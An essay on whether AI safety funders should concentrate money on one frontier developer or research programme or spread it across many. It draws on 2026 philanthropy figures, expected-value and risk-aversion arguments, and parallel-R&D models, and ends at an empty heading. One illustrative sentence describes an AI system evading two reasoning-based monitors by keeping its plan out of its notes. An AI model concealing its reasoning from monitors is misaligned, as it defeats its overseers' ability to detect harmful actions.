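# Should AI Safety Funders Concentrate on One Frontier Effort or Diversify?

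## What safety funders are choosing between

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, either because people misuse it or because it acts against its developers' intentions. Safety funders are the foundations, individual donors, company funds and public bodies that pay for this work. They fund university groups, institutes that test AI models or study how they work inside, policy organisations, training courses, and sometimes the companies that build the models. Because budgets are finite and nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable system reliably safe, funders have to decide whether to concentrate most of their money on the one effort that looks best or diversify by spreading it over several.

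A donor with $1 billion to give could put all of it into one frontier developer, an organisation that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability. She would pick one whose leaders seem to take safety seriously and buy its shares or fund its safety research, hoping that the most careful company will also be the one that others have to follow. She could instead found a single large research programme, with one director, one plan and enough computing power for experiments that small groups cannot afford. Or she could make two hundred grants of $5 million each to groups that disagree about what the problem is.

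### Grantmakers, research approaches and developers

The donor's options combine three decisions. The first is how many grantmakers, whether people or institutions, use their own judgement about who gets money. The second is how many different research approaches to making AI safe receive support. The third is how many frontier developers, if any, the money strengthens. Funders can, and do, concentrate at one of these levels while diversifying at another.

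Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, acknowledged in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it and its largest funding partner, the foundation Good Ventures, provide a large share of philanthropic money for AI safety. The field therefore relies heavily on one set of judgements about what to fund. The grants themselves support a wide range of work. They have funded Cybench, a Stanford benchmark that measures how well AI models can hack, and Redwood Research, which designs safeguards meant to hold even when a model tries to get around them. They have also funded Theorem, which works on mathematical proofs that AI-written code is correct, and MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. A donor who gives her whole budget to Coefficient Giving to distribute is therefore concentrating on one grantmaker while diversifying across approaches.

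The reverse is just as easy to arrange. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is a nonprofit whose founders include cryptographers. They want to do for AI what cryptography did for secrecy, by defining exactly what "safe" means and then building mechanisms whose guarantees engineers can analyse before anyone deploys the system. They argue that testing can find failures but cannot establish that a whole class of failures is absent. If fifty donors independently gave all their money to RESI, they would all be funding one research approach, and no developer would receive anything.

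Spreading money over several developers can increase the risk that funders are trying to hedge against, which spreading it over research groups normally does not. A second team working on mathematical guarantees normally leaves the first team's chances of success unchanged, or improves them by publishing what it learns. A second well-funded developer, however, competes with the first for customers and staff, and either may respond by spending less time on testing. Race dynamics, the effects of competition on developers' speed and care, therefore matter much more at this level than at the other two.

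The levels are also not fully independent. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has argued that frontier developers are uniquely placed to do alignment research (work on making a model's behaviour match what people intend) when it requires access to the newest models and a great deal of computing power. It also holds that independent, exploratory research can expand the range of ideas. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the first claim, but the practical point is hard to dispute, because an outside group cannot experiment on a model's inner workings without access to them. A donor who refuses on principle to support any developer may therefore have to give up some research approaches, unless she can negotiate access for outsiders. A donor who supports only developers risks funding the approaches that suit their products and missing others.

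### How funders compare one grant with another

Four ideas recur in nearly every argument about the choice.

The expected value of a grant is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a $10 million grant has a one-in-ten chance of uncovering 50 serious flaws in AI models, and otherwise uncovers none. Its expected value is 5 flaws. Another grant of the same size is certain to uncover 4. A funder who goes by expected value alone picks the first, even though it has a nine-in-ten chance of uncovering nothing. Many people are uncomfortable with that choice, and much of the dispute over concentration is about whether they should be.

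Marginal return is the good done by the next dollar a recipient gets, which may differ greatly from the average good done per dollar so far. A group that tested ten models last year on $5 million has a good record, but if it cannot find more engineers, another $1 million may add nothing. An unknown group with staff ready to start might test one more model with the same money.

The distinction bears directly on the donor with $1 billion. Shortly before Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reported that the sale could raise as much as $100 billion. Her whole fortune is one per cent of that, and the company would very likely have carried out nearly all the same plans without it. She needs some reason to think that her money would buy something other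 investors' money does not, such as a binding condition on how the company spends it. The same sum would make much more difference among nonprofits, provided they could use it well. Coefficient Giving's staff maintain that they can typically point outside donors to grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal grant in AI safety. This is their own estimate, made in an appeal for new donors, but part of the reason they give is mundane: Good Ventures declines some good opportunities, which other donors can then fund.

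Diminishing returns set in when each further dollar to the same recipient does less good than the one before. A research programme might solve 6 open problems with its first $10 million, 3 with its second and 1 with its third, because it takes on the easiest problems and hires the best people first. A weaker rival might solve 4, then 2, then 1. A funder with $10 million would get the most problems solved by giving it all to the stronger programme. With $20 million, she would get 9 solved by funding only the stronger programme and 10 by splitting the money evenly, even though she still thinks the same programme is better.

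Correlated failure is the tendency of several approaches to fail under the same conditions. Say a company watches an AI system with two monitoring tools, each of which misses one harmful action in ten. If their misses are unrelated, both tools will miss only one harmful action in a hundred. But if both work by reading the notes the system writes to itself while it reasons, a system that keeps its plan out of those notes gets past both, and the second tool adds almost nothing. Research portfolios can have this weakness too. Twenty grants that all depend on one assumption about how future models will behave are less diversified than three grants with no such shared assumption, so the number of grants a funder makes is a poor guide to how well protected she is.

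### The money in late 2026

Philanthropy for AI safety has been small until now. Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropists spent roughly $9 billion to $15 billion on fighting climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies they gave between $450 million and $750 million to AI safety and security that year. This figure excludes government programmes and the research that developers fund themselves. It also predates the events that made the people and institutions around two AI companies some of the largest potential donors in the world.

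Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, which Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values at $112 billion at the listing price. In October, Sataua valued the same pledge at $79.4 billion, using the price from the last private funding round. The difference of more than $30 billion comes entirely from the share price, an early sign of the risk of keeping charitable money in one company's stock.

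It is unclear how much of this will reach AI safety, or when. In its filing for the listing, Anthropic called the pledges voluntary and revocable and left their timing and recipients uncertain. The founders may give through donor-advised funds, which let donors recommend grants years after paying the money in, so a founder could honour the pledge in full well before any research group received money. The stated purpose is "philanthropic causes" in general. When the chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay on the risks of AI, he argued that people who grow rich from the technology have a responsibility to address its economic consequences, which is a different aim from making the systems safe. Sataua calculated that each founder could give away 98 per cent of the stake held at the listing and still help decide how the founders' joint controlling vote is cast.

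The company itself plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation, in an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Olson (2026) reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the fund will be a wholly owned company that can make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. Anthropic said the fund might address AI's effects on jobs. It also said that its safety research, including interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), will continue inside the company, while the fund makes other kinds of giving possible. The fund would be one of the largest charitable funds ever created, but under these plans it might add little to the budgets of independent safety researchers.

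Anthropic's employees are another source, and could change the number of grantmakers more than either of the others. About half of them take part in the company's donation-matching schemes, Olson reported, and Anthropic matched early hires' gifts at three to one. Many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Their giving will then bring the field more money, but it will add many independent judgements only if they choose recipients themselves rather than mostly following the same few advisers. Pollard also cited a widely shared estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the valuations of leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. The estimate is rough, counts intended rather than actual gifts, and covers all causes, including global health and animal welfare.

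The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owns 26 per cent of the company. Olson valued that stake at about $130 billion in October 2026. The foundation's grants so far have been much smaller. Its first round awarded $40.5 million to 208 American nonprofits, its largest outside commitment by then, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). A second round awarded $50 million to the 163 organisations listed in the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). Neither round was safety funding in any ordinary sense. The recipients' work includes supporting veterans' mental health, teaching people to use AI and running local newspapers.

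Money for safety comes through the foundation's programme on "AI resilience". In his mid-2026 essay *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million of grants under this heading and expected to invest over $1 billion across all its programmes in the following year. The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* pointed out that the foundation had not said how quickly it would pay out the $25 billion it had earlier committed to resilience and health research together. The resilience grants, the two community rounds and the $100 million of health grants that Zaremba also mentioned add up to about $320 million, or a quarter of one per cent of the stake.

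Even the resilience money is only partly for AI safety in the narrow sense. The programme's four areas are defence against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity for institutions that cannot afford enough of it, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of the models themselves. Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, explained this breadth by saying that the company's early team thought a good outcome depended primarily on solving the technical problem of alignment, whereas the foundation now treats alignment as one part of a larger task that also needs independent testing institutions and public infrastructure. The foundation has diversified across approaches but still makes the decisions itself.

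The pledges could still greatly increase funding for a field this small. If Anthropic's founders paid out $112 billion evenly over twenty years and a tenth of it went to AI safety, the field would receive $560 million a year, about as much as all philanthropists gave it in 2024. Doubling the budget does not double the number of experienced researchers or well-run organisations, so the recipients that new donors find first could quickly reach diminishing returns.

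### The evidence that bears on the choice

A funder who knows the probabilities and returns can use expected-value theory to find the best way to divide a budget, but in AI safety both are mostly guesses. Economists have modelled sponsors who fund several approaches to one goal at once. Those sponsors can usually recognise success, whereas a safety method that works on today's models may fail without warning on a more capable one. Game theorists have studied how competition affects how carefully developers work, and their results depend on what they assume each developer knows about its rivals.

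Historical cases offer more detail. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and later government programmes for missiles, vaccines and defence research show large sponsors adding and dropping approaches under pressure, though nobody can rerun them with the budget divided differently. Statistical studies of science funding compare thousands of grants, but they mostly count papers and citations, and a much-cited paper doesn't necessarily make any AI system safer. Researchers can directly measure whether safety methods fail together, but only on existing models. A few safety funders have already tried the donor's first option, backing a developer. There are too few of them for statistical analysis, and they did it too recently for anyone to know the results.

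## When expected value favours one recipient and when it favours many

### Why a small donor should pick one charity

The economist Steven Landsburg argued in *Giving your all* (1997) that a donor should give all her money to one charity if her gifts are small compared with the charities' budgets and she cares only about the people they help. He contrasted her with an investor, who makes real progress towards owning enough technology shares by buying shares in one technology company, and can sensibly buy something else next. A $100 gift to a famine charity leaves famine almost exactly as large a problem as it was, so if that charity was the best use of the donor's first $100, it is also the best use of her second.

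The algebra is short. Suppose three AI safety groups have budgets of x, y and z dollars and together do an amount of good U(x, y, z). A donor with C dollars adds Δx, Δy and Δz to those budgets. When the additions are small, the extra good is very close to

U_x Δx + U_y Δy + U_z Δz,

where U_x, U_y and U_z are the three groups' marginal returns. Her gift is too small to change these numbers, so every one of her C dollars does most good in the group with the largest.

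Many donors say they split their gifts because they are unsure which charity is best. Landsburg replied that if a donor's best guess is good enough to direct the first cheque, it is good enough to direct the second. He also asked donors to imagine that a stranger had just given $100 to their favourite charity. Few would respond by switching to their second choice, and it is hard to see why their own earlier gift should make them switch when a stranger's does not. He concluded that people who split are partly buying satisfaction for themselves. An experiment by the economist Clair Null gives this some support. She asked 200 donors to divide a gift among charities, with matching funds that made some choices more productive than others. Most gave to several development charities with similar missions, and donors lost matching funds worth 25 per cent of their gifts. Null attributed two-thirds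 of the splitting to the pleasure of giving and the rest to dislike of risk. Professional grantmakers may have better reasons to split than these ordinary donors did.

The argument assumes that the donor's total giving is fixed, which the journalist Felix Salmon disputed in *On giving to charity*. If a second appeal draws out money she would otherwise have spent on herself, supporting two charities may do more good than supporting one. The argument also requires two conditions that *The one charity theorem*, a short informal proof of the same result, calls smoothness and smallness. Smoothness fails when a group needs exactly $20,000 more to hire someone and can do nothing with less, though a donor who does not know what others will give can rarely exploit such a threshold. Smallness fails more often in AI safety. A gift of $200,000 is tiny beside the field's yearly budget but could double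 the income of a two-person group. The donor might then reasonably support several such groups within one research approach but still have no reason to support a second approach.

### Whose risk is the donor reducing?

Landsburg assumed that an altruist has no reason to reduce her personal risk of achieving nothing. *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (Buchak 2023) challenges this with the example of a donor who has $200 to give and two charities to choose from. Each $100 does 2 units of good if the charity is effective and 1 if it isn't. Each charity has an even chance of being effective, independently of the other. Giving everything to one produces 2 units or 4, with equal probability. Splitting the money evenly produces 3 units half the time, 2 units a quarter of the time and 4 units a quarter of the time. The expected value is 3 units either way, so a donor who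 goes by expected value is indifferent.

Buchak thinks a rational donor may give extra weight to bad outcomes. One way to do this is to weight each additional unit by the square of its probability. Both plans guarantee 2 units. Under the split, the third unit has a 75 per cent chance and counts for 0.5625, and the fourth has a 25 per cent chance and counts for 0.0625, for a total of 2.625. Under the single gift, the third and fourth units have a 50 per cent chance each and each count for 0.25, for a total of 2.5. The cautious donor therefore splits, and would still split if one charity were slightly better.

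Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues reply in *On the desire to make a difference* (2022) that a donor who hedges in this way may be protecting her own record while doing less for the people she wants to help. In one of their examples, two donors each choose between a safe grant, which saves two lives but does a little harm, and a risky grant, which saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky grants will work. A donor who wants to avoid achieving nothing takes the safe grant. If both donors do so, they save four lives in total and do the harm twice, whereas the two risky grants together would have been certain to save four lives and would have done no harm.

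Two approaches to AI safety research may rest on opposite assumptions about future models. If one donor gives only to the first and another gives only to the second, the field is hedged even though both donors have concentrated. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, rejects risk aversion altogether in choices that affect other people's welfare. Buchak's theory allows risk aversion, but it does not always recommend splitting donations. Under her theory, a cautious donor gives everything to the less popular charity if others are already giving heavily to its rival. Such a donor also prefers a grant that makes a catastrophe less likely to one that adds the same expected good in ordinary conditions. A cautious safety funder might therefore put all her money into whichever approach helps in the worst scenarios.

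### What changes for a large funder

Suppose 5,000 donors each give $10,000 to the group that one adviser recommends. Each has followed Landsburg's advice correctly, but together they have given $50 million, enough to exhaust the group's best uses for money. The adviser therefore has to calculate as a single large funder would.

A large funder changes marginal returns as she spends. Suppose she divides a fixed budget between two programmes. If the last dollar in the first does more good than the last dollar in the second, she can do more good by moving a dollar from the second to the first. With diminishing returns, each move narrows the gap, until the last dollar does equal good in both and no further move helps. The same reasoning applies to any number of recipients. Marginal returns should be equal across everyone she funds, and she should give nothing to anyone whose first dollar would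 do less good than the last dollar given to the others.

Suppose two programmes with budgets of x and y million dollars produce a total value of a ln(x) + b ln(y). The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly, so each programme has diminishing returns. The marginal returns are a/x and b/y. If a = 3, b = 1 and the total budget is $100 million, total value is highest when 3/x = 1/y, which gives x = 3y. The funder should therefore put $75 million into the first programme and $25 million into the second. At that split, another $1 million would add about 0.04 units of value in either programme.

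Moderate errors in the split waste little money in this example. Dividing the $100 million evenly does as much good as dividing $88 million in the best proportions, and a 90–10 split does as much as $91 million, but a 99–1 split does only as much as $55 million. The logarithm exaggerates the harm of underfunding a programme, however, because it makes having no money infinitely bad, and real programmes usually have other supporters.

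Suppose the first programme already has $60 million from other donors and the second has $40 million. Their marginal returns are then 3/60, or 0.05, and 1/40, or 0.025. A donor with $10,000 should give it all to the first. A donor with $50 million should do the same, because the two returns become equal only when the first programme's budget reaches $120 million. A donor with $100 million should give $90 million to the first and $10 million to the second, which brings the totals to $150 million and $50 million. These donors apply the same rule and agree about both programmes, so whether they split depends only on how much they have to give.

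The rule can mislead when marginal returns rise with spending. If an experiment needs $80 million of computing power and is worthless with less, giving $50 million each to two such experiments produces nothing. Their marginal returns are equal, at zero, but the funder should have paid for one experiment in full. This is the strongest argument for the single large research programme that the donor with $1 billion was considering, provided the experiment can't be done more cheaply.

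### Sums, best attempts and weakest links

The calculation above adds up what different recipients achieve, which suits some safety work well. If two teams find and report different flaws in AI models, their combined contribution is the sum of their findings. The same is roughly true of two courses that train researchers.

In other work only the best attempt counts. If one group discovers a reliable way to detect deception by an AI model and publishes it, a rival's inferior detector adds little. Suppose each of several approaches has a 20 per cent chance of success, and the chances are independent. One approach gives a 20 per cent chance of a working method, two give 36 per cent, three give about 49 per cent and five give about 67 per cent. The third approach adds only 13 percentage points although it is as promising as the first, so returns diminish even among equally good projects. Putting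 all the money into one of the five is better only if five times the budget would raise its chance of success from 20 per cent to more than 67. That threshold would be lower if the approaches tended to fail together. How many to run at once also depends on their cost.

In other cases, the risk depends mainly on the least secure developer. Thieves who want a dangerous model will take it from the developer with the poorest security, so the defences of the others hardly matter. If three developers with equally dangerous models have security levels of 9, 7 and 3 out of 10, improving the first two achieves nothing until the third reaches 7. A funder should spend everything on the third developer up to that point and then raise the lowest two together. Expected value here favours concentrating on the least careful developer rather than the one that seems most responsible. The least careful developer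 may refuse the help, and general funding might let it build faster, so the money would have to pay for security work specifically or support rules that bind every developer.

Inventing a safety method depends on the best attempt, but getting every developer of sufficiently capable models to use it may depend on the most reluctant developer. A funder who backs ten research groups but nobody working on adoption has diversified across research approaches, yet the successful method could still go unused where it is needed most.

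### Betting on rare successes

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, set out its policy of "hits-based giving" in an essay. He judged grants by expected value, so he was willing to fund work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail if the possible success was large enough. His historical examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's research on crop yields, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill. He argued that philanthropists are well suited to such bets because they need neither make a profit nor justify themselves to a wide public. He therefore did not require strong evidence or expert agreement before making a grant.

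Hits-based giving allows risky grants but does not determine how many to make. If the results add up, ten grants that each have a one-in-ten chance of success have the same expected value whether they go to one approach or ten. Spreading them mainly changes the chance of at least one success. With ten unrelated grants, the chance of no success is still 35 per cent, and with fifty it is about 0.5 per cent.

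Famous successes are a biased sample, since few people write histories of failed foundations. Karnofsky acknowledged this but replied that his examples did not come from a huge pool of major philanthropists. A harder problem is that a run of failures looks the same whether the funder is bold and unlucky or just wrong. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* therefore proposed a study of how often the approach succeeds.

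Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* describes partial remedies. Staff forecast the odds of success and track the results, and the organisation lists disappointments, including pandemic-preparedness advocacy that lost momentum before most of the proposed money was authorised. It suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and sees this as a practical reason to favour safer grants in some cases. The three successes the paper describes at length involve protein design, housing and farm animals. A comparable success in AI safety would be harder to identify, because there is little evidence of who prevented a disaster that didn't happen.

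Expected value calculations should also count large possible harms. A grant with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths and a 10 per cent chance of causing 5,000 has an expected value of zero. This matters most when the recipient is a frontier developer, because its success could speed up an AI race as well as pay for safety research.

### Spending to find out what works

A funder who can move money later has a reason to support options that look inferior now. Tomasik recommends trying many charity start-ups to see which do best, instead of guessing in advance and funding only the favourite. He compares this with the explore-or-exploit problem in computing, in which a program sometimes tries an option that seems worse because the estimate of its value may be too low.

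Say a funder has $100 million. A familiar approach reliably solves 5 problems per $10 million. A new one has a 20 per cent chance of solving 15 problems per $10 million and an 80 per cent chance of solving 1, for an average of 3.8. Neither has diminishing returns. If the funder must allocate all the money today, she should choose the familiar approach and expect to solve 50 problems. If she can first spend $10 million on the new approach and see the result, she will 	put the other $90 million into it if it works and into the familiar approach if it doesn't. Her expected total rises to 66.8, even though the trial grant solves fewer problems on average than the same amount spent on the familiar approach.

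Much of that gain disappears if the trial is unreliable. Suppose that half the time a bad approach looks as successful as a good one. The funder will still follow the trial's result, because a new approach that passes averages 5.7 problems per $10 million. But her expected total falls to 52.4. In AI safety, small trial grants are therefore most valuable for questions that researchers can answer using existing models, such as whether a team can build a tool that works at all.

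Small donors can learn from other people's trials without splitting their own gifts. As long as somebody publishes the results, small donors can wait for those results and then give everything to the best recipient.

### Worldview diversification

Funders can disagree about values and methods as well as likely results. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) used "worldview" to mean a set of debatable beliefs about facts, values and methods that favours one kind of giving. He estimated that saving a year of human life through malaria prevention cost about $100, and that campaigns for hens could spare one hen a comparable amount of suffering for about one cent. Someone who values the two equally will think the hen campaigns are 10,000 times as effective per dollar, while someone who thinks hens do not suffer in a way that matters will think the campaigns are worthless.

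Karnofsky began with the case for funding only the worldview that seems best. He reasoned that a philanthropist faces nothing like bankruptcy, and that if one worldview seems 10,000 times better than the others, even a small chance that it is right could justify giving it everything. He still preferred to fund several worldviews, largely because of diminishing returns. In 2016, when the AI risk field was much smaller, he guessed that for causes like it, beyond some tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times the money would do only about twice the good.

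Karnofsky illustrated the effect with ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others. Suppose a tenth of the budget does one unit of good in an ordinary worldview, and ten times the money does twice as much good. Putting the whole budget into the best worldview then produces 2 × 5, or 10 units, while an even split produces 5 + 9, or 14. If that ratio held at every scale, equalising marginal returns would produce 15.7 units, by giving the best worldview 53 per cent of the money and each of the others about 5 per cent. Diminishing returns therefore justify funding all ten, with a heavy tilt towards the best.

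Karnofsky based one argument on fairness. If people with different values made an agreement before learning which of them would be rich, they might promise that whoever got the money would spend some of it on the others' causes. By his figures, the rich person's own cause would do at worst half as well as it could have, while the others' causes would do far better. He also valued the ability to change course, since a foundation with experienced staff in several fields can expand whichever later looks strongest.

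The current version, Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, relies most on the claim that worldviews may have no common scale of value. It accepts that dividing money according to how credible each worldview seems will not maximise impact by any single standard. This reasoning applies mainly to how much a foundation gives to AI safety as against global health or animal welfare. Two safety funders who disagree about whether misuse or disobedient models are the greater danger usually share the aim of preventing catastrophe, so they can roughly compare their approaches on one scale. Diminishing returns and learning can still justify diversifying across approaches within the field. Karnofsky did not recommend worldview diversification to individuals giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, or to anyone highly confident in one cause.

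*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* points out that fixed budgets for each worldview can leave every worldview worse off than necessary. For example, a funder might have separate annual budgets for human health and animal welfare. This year another $1 million would help 1,000 people or 4,000 animals, and next year it would help 4,000 people or 1,000 animals. Moving $1 million from health to animals this year and back again next year would help 3,000 more people and 3,000 more animals, which is better no matter how many animals the funder thinks equal a person.

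Commenters on the essay replied that organisations need steady income, and that letting each worldview save or borrow would remove much of the waste. One commenter also warned that with unlimited trading, if people worried about AI grow more alarmed every year, they may keep borrowing from the animal budget and never repay it. Separate budgets exist partly to protect the other causes in case the most alarmed people are wrong. A funder who keeps them accepts some waste in exchange for that protection, and should say how much waste is too much.

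### Does expected value trust the current model too much?

Critics complain that a funder who relies on expected value will give money to whatever rates highly under her current understanding of the problem. She can put a number on a plan to test AI models for known flaws, but a proposal that starts from a different understanding may look vague and score badly. These critics think she should fund a wide range of approaches whatever their estimated value.

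A funder who picks the proposal with the highest estimate will tend to overestimate how much good it will do. Suppose twenty proposals would each do 5 units of good, and her estimates scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 2. Her highest estimate will average about 8.7, so she will regularly expect far more than she gets. A careful calculation pulls estimates back towards the average, and pulls harder on the less reliable ones. If true values instead vary around 5 with a standard deviation of 1, a novel proposal estimated at 10, with a typical error of 2, should come down to 6. A familiar one estimated at 7, with a typical error of 0.5, should come down only to 6.6 and now ranks higher. This corrects the overestimation but puts unfamiliar ideas at a disadvantage. The best reason to fund them anyway is the value of learning, which tends to be greatest where the funder knows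 least and requires only a trial grant.

The funder may also have relied on one model instead of weighing several. Suppose approach A does 10 units of good if the first model is right and none otherwise, while approach B does 12 if the second is right and none otherwise. If she gives the first model a 60 per cent chance and the second 40 per cent, A is worth 6 on average and B is worth 4.8. With constant returns, she should still give A everything. If each approach's value instead grows with the square root of its budget, she should divide the money about 61 to 39. Doubt about the model is therefore a reason to split only if returns diminish or she has a chance to learn.

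So far the complaint counts against careless use of expected value, not against the principle itself. It is stronger when the funder cannot settle on probabilities. If Buchak's two charities rest on rival scientific theories, the donor might know only that one has a 25 per cent chance of being effective and the other 75 per cent, but not which is which. Giving everything to one charity then produces an expected 2.5 or 3.5 units, depending on which has the better odds, while splitting produces an expected 3 either way. A donor who assigns each charity a single probability will rate the options equally, but one who won't do so, and who dislikes not knowing the odds, has a reason to split that the ordinary calculation leaves out.

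A funder also cannot calculate the value of approaches she has never heard of. She can pay people with different assumptions to look for them, and give those people some money to spend at their own discretion. Experience with such grants might help her decide how much to give, but in a field this young she will mostly have to guess.

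## Economic models of parallel research

A funder who needs only one approach to succeed must still decide how many to pay for at once. Economists call simultaneous attempts at the same goal parallel paths. Economic models of parallel paths date from around 1960 and were mainly meant to advise the American military on developing weapons, but inventors had used the method long before. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, mentions the 1,600 materials that Thomas Edison reportedly tested for his lamp filament, the 81 compounds that DuPont made in the search that led to nylon, and the five methods of producing fissile material that the American atomic bomb programme started with. He adds that nobody has systematic evidence of how widely sponsors use parallel paths. Economists have relied on worked examples and simulations, because a list of famous successes can't show whether the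 extra paths were worth their cost.

### Nelson's fighter aircraft

The economist Richard Nelson published the best-known example in 1961. In his example, an air force wants a new fighter and has several possible designs. Building and flying a prototype of any design costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The test flights show whether the design is good or poor, and the probability that it is good is 0.4. Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months. Engineers can make a poor design work too, but they need $100 million and 50 months.

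Say the air force builds n prototypes at once and then finishes one of them, picking a good one if there is any. The chance that all of them are poor is 0.6ⁿ. On average the programme costs

10n + 50 + 50 × 0.6ⁿ million dollars

and takes

40 + 30 × 0.6ⁿ months.

The last term in each formula is the extra cost or time of finishing a poor design, multiplied by the chance of having to do so. With one prototype, the average cost is 10 + 50 + 30, or $90 million, and the average time is 40 + 18, or 58 months. With two, the cost is 20 + 50 + 18, or $88 million, and the time is 50.8 months. With three, the cost is 30 + 50 + 10.8, or $90.8 million, and the time is 46.5 months.

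The second prototype costs $10 million but cuts the chance of being left with only poor designs from 60 per cent to 36, which saves an expected $12 million (24 per cent of $50 million). The third saves only $7.2 million, so the air force should build it only if time is valuable. If each month of delay costs $1 million, as Nelson assumed, the total cost is $148 million with one prototype, $138.8 million with two, $137.3 million with three and $140.4 million with four, so three is the best number.

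Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, argued that the case for parallel development was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, did not know which design was best and could build prototypes for a small fraction of the cost of the whole system. A safety funder's nearest equivalent to a prototype is a small trial grant.

### Trying designs one after another

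Scherer pointed out that Nelson had compared parallel plans only with a single attempt. The air force could also follow a series strategy, testing one design and starting on another only if the first turns out to be poor. If it allows itself up to three designs, it always pays for the first prototype, pays for the second with probability 0.6 and pays for the third with probability 0.36. It finds a good design with probability 0.784 and otherwise finishes the third poor one. The average cost is

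10 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36) + 50 × 0.784 + 100 × 0.216 = 19.6 + 39.2 + 21.6 = $80.4 million,

and the average time is

20 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36) + 20 × 0.784 + 50 × 0.216 = 39.2 + 15.7 + 10.8 = 65.7 months.

The series strategy is $7.6 million cheaper than two parallel paths but takes 14.9 months longer, so the break-even point is about $0.51 million per month of delay. If delay costs less than that, the series strategy beats every one of Nelson's parallel plans.

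The air force can also combine the methods by testing two designs at once and testing two more only if both are poor. With Nelson's figures, this costs slightly more than the series strategy and takes slightly longer than two parallel paths.

| Plan | Average cost ($ million) | Average time (months) | Total if delay costs $0.2 million a month | Total if delay costs $1 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
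| One design | 90.0 | 58.0 | 101.6 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 98.2 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 100.1 | 137.3 |
| Up to three, one at a time | 80.4 | 65.7 | 93.5 | 146.1 |
| Two at once, then two more if needed | 83.7 | 51.1 | 93.9 | 134.8 |

The combined plan is the best of the five when delay is expensive and within half a million dollars of the best when delay is cheap. A funder who is unsure what delay costs would therefore lose little by choosing it.

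Scherer also objected to charging a flat fee for each month of delay. What a sponsor loses by finishing late is whatever the finished product would have done in the meantime. He proposed choosing the completion date T that maximises

∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt − C(T), with the integral running from T to H.

Here v(t) is the benefit per year at time t, r is the rate at which the sponsor discounts later benefits, H is the last date she cares about and C(T) is the cost of finishing by T. Under this formula, a delay may reduce the benefit hardly at all in one year and a great deal in another, which matters for AI safety.

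### How many paths and how many rounds

In Nelson's model, the air force always gets a fighter in the end, but a safety funder may get nothing. Scherer simulated projects that can fail, as most early attempts to find a new drug do. Each trial costs $1,000 and has a 1 per cent chance of success, and one success brings in $25,000 a year until year 25. If the sponsor must run every trial in the first year, the most profitable number is 108, which gives a 66 per cent chance of at least one success.

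If she has two years, the best plan is to run 87 trials in the first year and, if they all fail, another 87 in the second. Her chance of success rises to 83 per cent. Because she often stops after the first round, she runs about 123 trials on average, only 15 more than with one year. Allowing a second round raises profit substantially, but a third and fourth add little.

Scherer assumed that the sponsor learns nothing from failed trials. A sponsor who does learn from them has more reason to run trials in rounds, but she has more reason to run them at the same time if the teams can help one another.

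The first round should usually be the smallest. In another of Scherer's calculations, each project had a 5 per cent chance of success and the sponsor wanted a 95 per cent chance overall. The cheapest schedule over six periods began with 6 projects, followed by rounds of 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, each funded only if every earlier project had failed. Putting the large rounds last saves money because the sponsor will probably never need them.

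The two general results of this work are that a sponsor should pay for more paths when success is worth more and when each path is less likely to succeed. The second result holds only if success is valuable enough to justify trying. With a 1 per cent chance of success per trial, no number of trials was profitable once the benefits fell much below $10,000 a year. A safety funder who cites each approach's low chance of success as a reason to back many approaches also has to believe that a success would be very valuable.

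In those simulations, every success was worth the same. Real inventions vary widely in value, and Scherer cites studies in which the most profitable tenth accounted for between 48 and 93 per cent of the profit. He represented this with a dartboard of 100 squares, most worth little and a few worth a great deal. Each throw hits a random square, and hitting the same square again earns nothing. When a throw cost $4,000 or less, profit was highest at 100 throws, the most he tried. At $8,000 a throw, 20 throws earned an average of $80,650 and 40 earned $62,979.

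The exact numbers are unreliable because Scherer simulated only 40 boards, and the best square was worth $58,010 on one and more than $1 million on another. At $6,000 a throw, profit had one peak at 20 throws and a higher one at 50, which he attributed partly to luck. But the simulation does support making many attempts when trials are cheap and the best outcomes are far better than the typical one.

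Scherer warned that all this depends on the throws being independent. An organisation that runs many trials but favours a few broad technical approaches will keep hitting the same squares. Fifty independent throws hit about 40 different squares on average, but only about 22 if they are confined to a quarter of the board. A funder whose fifty grantees all trained in the same few groups may have the same problem.

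### Which approach to try first

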